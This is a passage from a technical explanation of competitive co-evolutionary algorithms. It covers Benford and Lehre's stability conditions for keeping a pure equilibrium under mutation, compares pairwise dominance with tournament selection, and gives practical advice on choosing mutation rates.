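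The same players learn well when measured by their average results. Mertikopoulos and colleagues measure a player's average loss compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This is also called regret, but it compares strategies over time, not agents in one environment. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and each side's strategy, averaged over time, approaches the equilibrium, even though its latest strategy may be far from it. This is a theoretical reason to keep a mixture of past agents and not just the last one.

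The equations assume infinitely small steps, but a genetic algorithm updates one whole generation at a time. Suppose both populations use roulette-wheel selection without mutation, again starting with 80 per cent of agents and 50 per cent of traps on the left.

| Generation | Agents that go left | Traps on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |
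| 4 | 0.4% | 50% |

The shares now spiral outwards. In a population of 100, the agents that go left would probably die out by generation 4, and only mutation could bring them back.

### Keeping an equilibrium once it is found

Even when a game has a pure equilibrium, the populations may lose it. Benford and Lehre wanted to know how much mutation an algorithm can use without this happening. One practical reason is that it is hard to know when to stop without a fixed fitness score. If the populations reliably keep an equilibrium, the user can stop late without losing it.

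The definition of stability uses the share of all possible agent–environment pairs that are at the equilibrium. If 75 per cent of the agents are the equilibrium agent x\* and 75 per cent of the environments are its counterpart y\*, that share is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent. An algorithm is γ-stable if, whenever it starts with at least a share γ at the equilibrium, it keeps that share for a number of generations exponential in the population size. The chance of losing it sooner must be exponentially small.

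Whether this holds depends on a contest between selection and mutation. Say a share a of the agents are x\* and a share b of the environments are y\*, and the equilibrium is strict and unique. Pairwise dominance is certain to select x\* if both of the agents it draws are x\*. It is also certain to do so if only one of them is x\* but the first environment is y\*, because no other agent does as well there. The chance of selecting x\* is therefore at least

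a² + 2a(1 − a)b.

When a and b are both 0.75, this is 0.84, and the same calculation applies to y\*. Selection therefore raises the expected share of equilibrium pairs from 56 to about 71 per cent. Mutation then changes some of these pairs, but the share stays above 56 per cent if the chance that a pair remains unchanged is more than about 0.79 (0.5625/0.712).

Benford and Lehre's general condition for pairwise dominance is that this chance must exceed

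(3√γ − 2γ)⁻².

| Equilibrium share on each side | γ | Chance of an unchanged pair must exceed | Flips per genome must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | impossible |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.5625 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The last column assumes long genomes, for which the chance that both members of a pair are unchanged is about e^(−2χ). The condition is easiest to meet at γ = 9/16, where the exact bound is 64/81. It cannot be met at a share of 25 per cent or less. Benford and Lehre also constructed games in which the algorithm is unstable at any higher mutation rate, so no better guarantee can hold for every game with a unique strict equilibrium.

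A weaker guarantee has been proved for the case where several agents or environments count equally as the solution. This case is more realistic for many environments, because two mazes that differ only in a corner the agent never visits are equally hard. In the gopher traps, seven of the nine free cells made no difference to the deadliest design. The guarantee's easiest case allows only about 0.04 flips per genome.

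### Stronger selection tolerates more mutation

In zero-sum games, the guarantees are better. Benford and Lehre also analysed a tournament, which draws k agents and l environments and keeps the agent with the best worst result. It then makes fresh draws to choose the environment in the same way. With k = l = 10, the condition for stability is that the chance of an unchanged pair exceeds

γ / [(1 − (1 − γ)¹⁰)²].

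If a quarter of the environments are y\*, ten draws include none of them only 5.6 per cent of the time, so selection rarely misses the equilibrium. For γ = 0.25 the bound is about 0.28, or about 0.63 flips per genome.

The table shows the results of their formulas for zero-sum games with a unique strict equilibrium, long genomes and γ = 0.25. The second column is the number of payoffs the program must evaluate to select one agent and one environment.

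| Selection method | Evaluations per selected pair | Stable below | Not stable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise dominance | 3 | 0.18 flips | 0.28 flips |
| Tournament, k = l = 2 | 8 | 0.27 flips | 0.28 flips |
| Tournament, k = l = 10 | 200 | 0.63 flips | 0.66 flips |

The large tournament tolerates more than three times as much mutation as pairwise dominance, which leaves more room for exploration, but it needs 67 times as many evaluations. With 100 pairs per generation and a simulator that takes a minute per run, a generation would take about two weeks instead of five hours. If the simulator is slow, lowering the mutation rate is probably better than using the large tournament.

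Benford and Lehre tested the theory with 50-bit genomes on three zero-sum games: a version of Lehre's game, a game with randomly generated payoffs, and one from earlier work on games that are hard for learning algorithms. They started populations of 10,000 with different shares of the known equilibrium, varied the mutation rate, and ran each combination 25 times. For both pairwise dominance and the tournament, the line between stable and unstable settings fell between the two theoretical bounds in every game. Its position varied from game to game, which suggests that the gap between the bounds reflects real differences between the games and not just a loose proof.

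Each run lasted 400,000 payoff evaluations, which is only about 13 generations of pairwise dominance at three evaluations per selected pair. Chance has little effect in populations this large, so a share that is going to shrink usually starts shrinking at once. The experiments are therefore good evidence about where the boundary lies, but they do not test whether the populations keep an equilibrium for an exponentially long time.

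### Between finding and keeping

Lehre measures runtime only until the populations first contain a solution, whereas the stability guarantees assume that solutions already make up a substantial share. With two populations of 10,000, a newly found equilibrium pair might be one of 100 million possible pairs. None of the general guarantees covers a share near zero, although Benford and Lehre did see stability from such small shares in some of their test games. They list designing an algorithm with this property as a goal for future work.

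They can connect the two stages if a separate proof limits the expected time to reach a share γ from any starting point. Suppose this limit is τ(λ) for populations of size λ, and the algorithm is γ-stable. In every generation, the program outputs the agent with the best worst result in the current populations, and the corresponding environment. In a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, the average loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight then ends up no higher than

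τ(λ) × e^(−cλ),

where c is a positive constant. The populations seldom lose the equilibrium, and when they do, they find it again within a reasonable time. If τ grows only polynomially, larger populations make the loss negligible. The theorem does not give the value of c, so a user cannot calculate from it how large a population has to be.

### Where the assumptions fail

All the stability guarantees above require a strict equilibrium in pure strategies. The two-door game has none, so the guarantees do not apply to it. If a zero-sum game has a strict equilibrium between a single agent and a single environment, that equilibrium is the only one. The learning rules of Mertikopoulos and colleagues converge in exactly these games, so the stability results do not contradict the results on circling, which apply to different games.

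Strictness also excludes an agent that solves every solvable maze, which is the outcome many trainers hope for, because the designer then loses nothing by switching from one solvable maze to another. Hillis's parasites likewise lose nothing by switching between tests once a network sorts every input, so the tests that would expose a faulty network can disappear.

The theorems also assume that the program has the exact value of each payoff. Suppose the equilibrium agent passes an environment in 60 per cent of its runs and a rival passes in 50 per cent. If the program runs each agent once, the equilibrium agent does better in only 30 per cent of comparisons, the rival does better in 20 per cent, and the rest are ties. With 100 runs each, the equilibrium agent is ahead about 91 per cent of the time, but the theorems assume it always is. An agent that keeps learning adds a further problem, because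 its payoff in the same environment changes between tests.

The mutation condition depends on the chance that a genome is copied unchanged, which is zero if a program adds a little noise to every weight of a neural network. Such a program may still keep a good strategy, since tiny changes in the weights often leave behaviour the same, but the theorems cannot be used to prove it. They also leave out crossover and the common practice of always copying the best genome. In co-evolution, that practice preserves only the candidate that does best against current opponents, which may not be the equilibrium agent.

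### What a practitioner can use

The most widely applicable advice is to write down the solution concept before the run and make selection and reporting match it. For example, a tester who wants the best worst-case performance should select for it, because selecting by average performance may eliminate robust agents long before the tester searches the final population for one.

The theorems also suggest a better way to set the mutation rate, which is to choose the average number of flips per genome and divide it by the genome's length to get the rate per bit. For a 140-bit genome like those in Sipper's first experiment, 0.12 flips per genome means a rate of about 0.0009 per bit. This is a cautious starting point for pairwise dominance, but it isn't guaranteed to work with a noisy simulator. The user can raise the rate if progress is too slow, but with only two candidates per selection there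 is good reason to stay well below 0.69 flips per genome.

Users can check their settings directly with a version of Benford and Lehre's experiment. They take a small version of the task with a known good agent and a known hard environment, plant copies of both in the populations, and watch whether their shares grow or shrink. This test includes the real simulator's noise and whatever crossover the program uses. If the planted pair disappears within a few generations, the settings are unlikely to preserve a better pair that the search finds. Users can then try less mutation, stronger selection or more runs per comparison. If the shares of several strategies keep rising and falling in turn, the task may have no pure equilibrium, and lowering the mutation rate will not create one.
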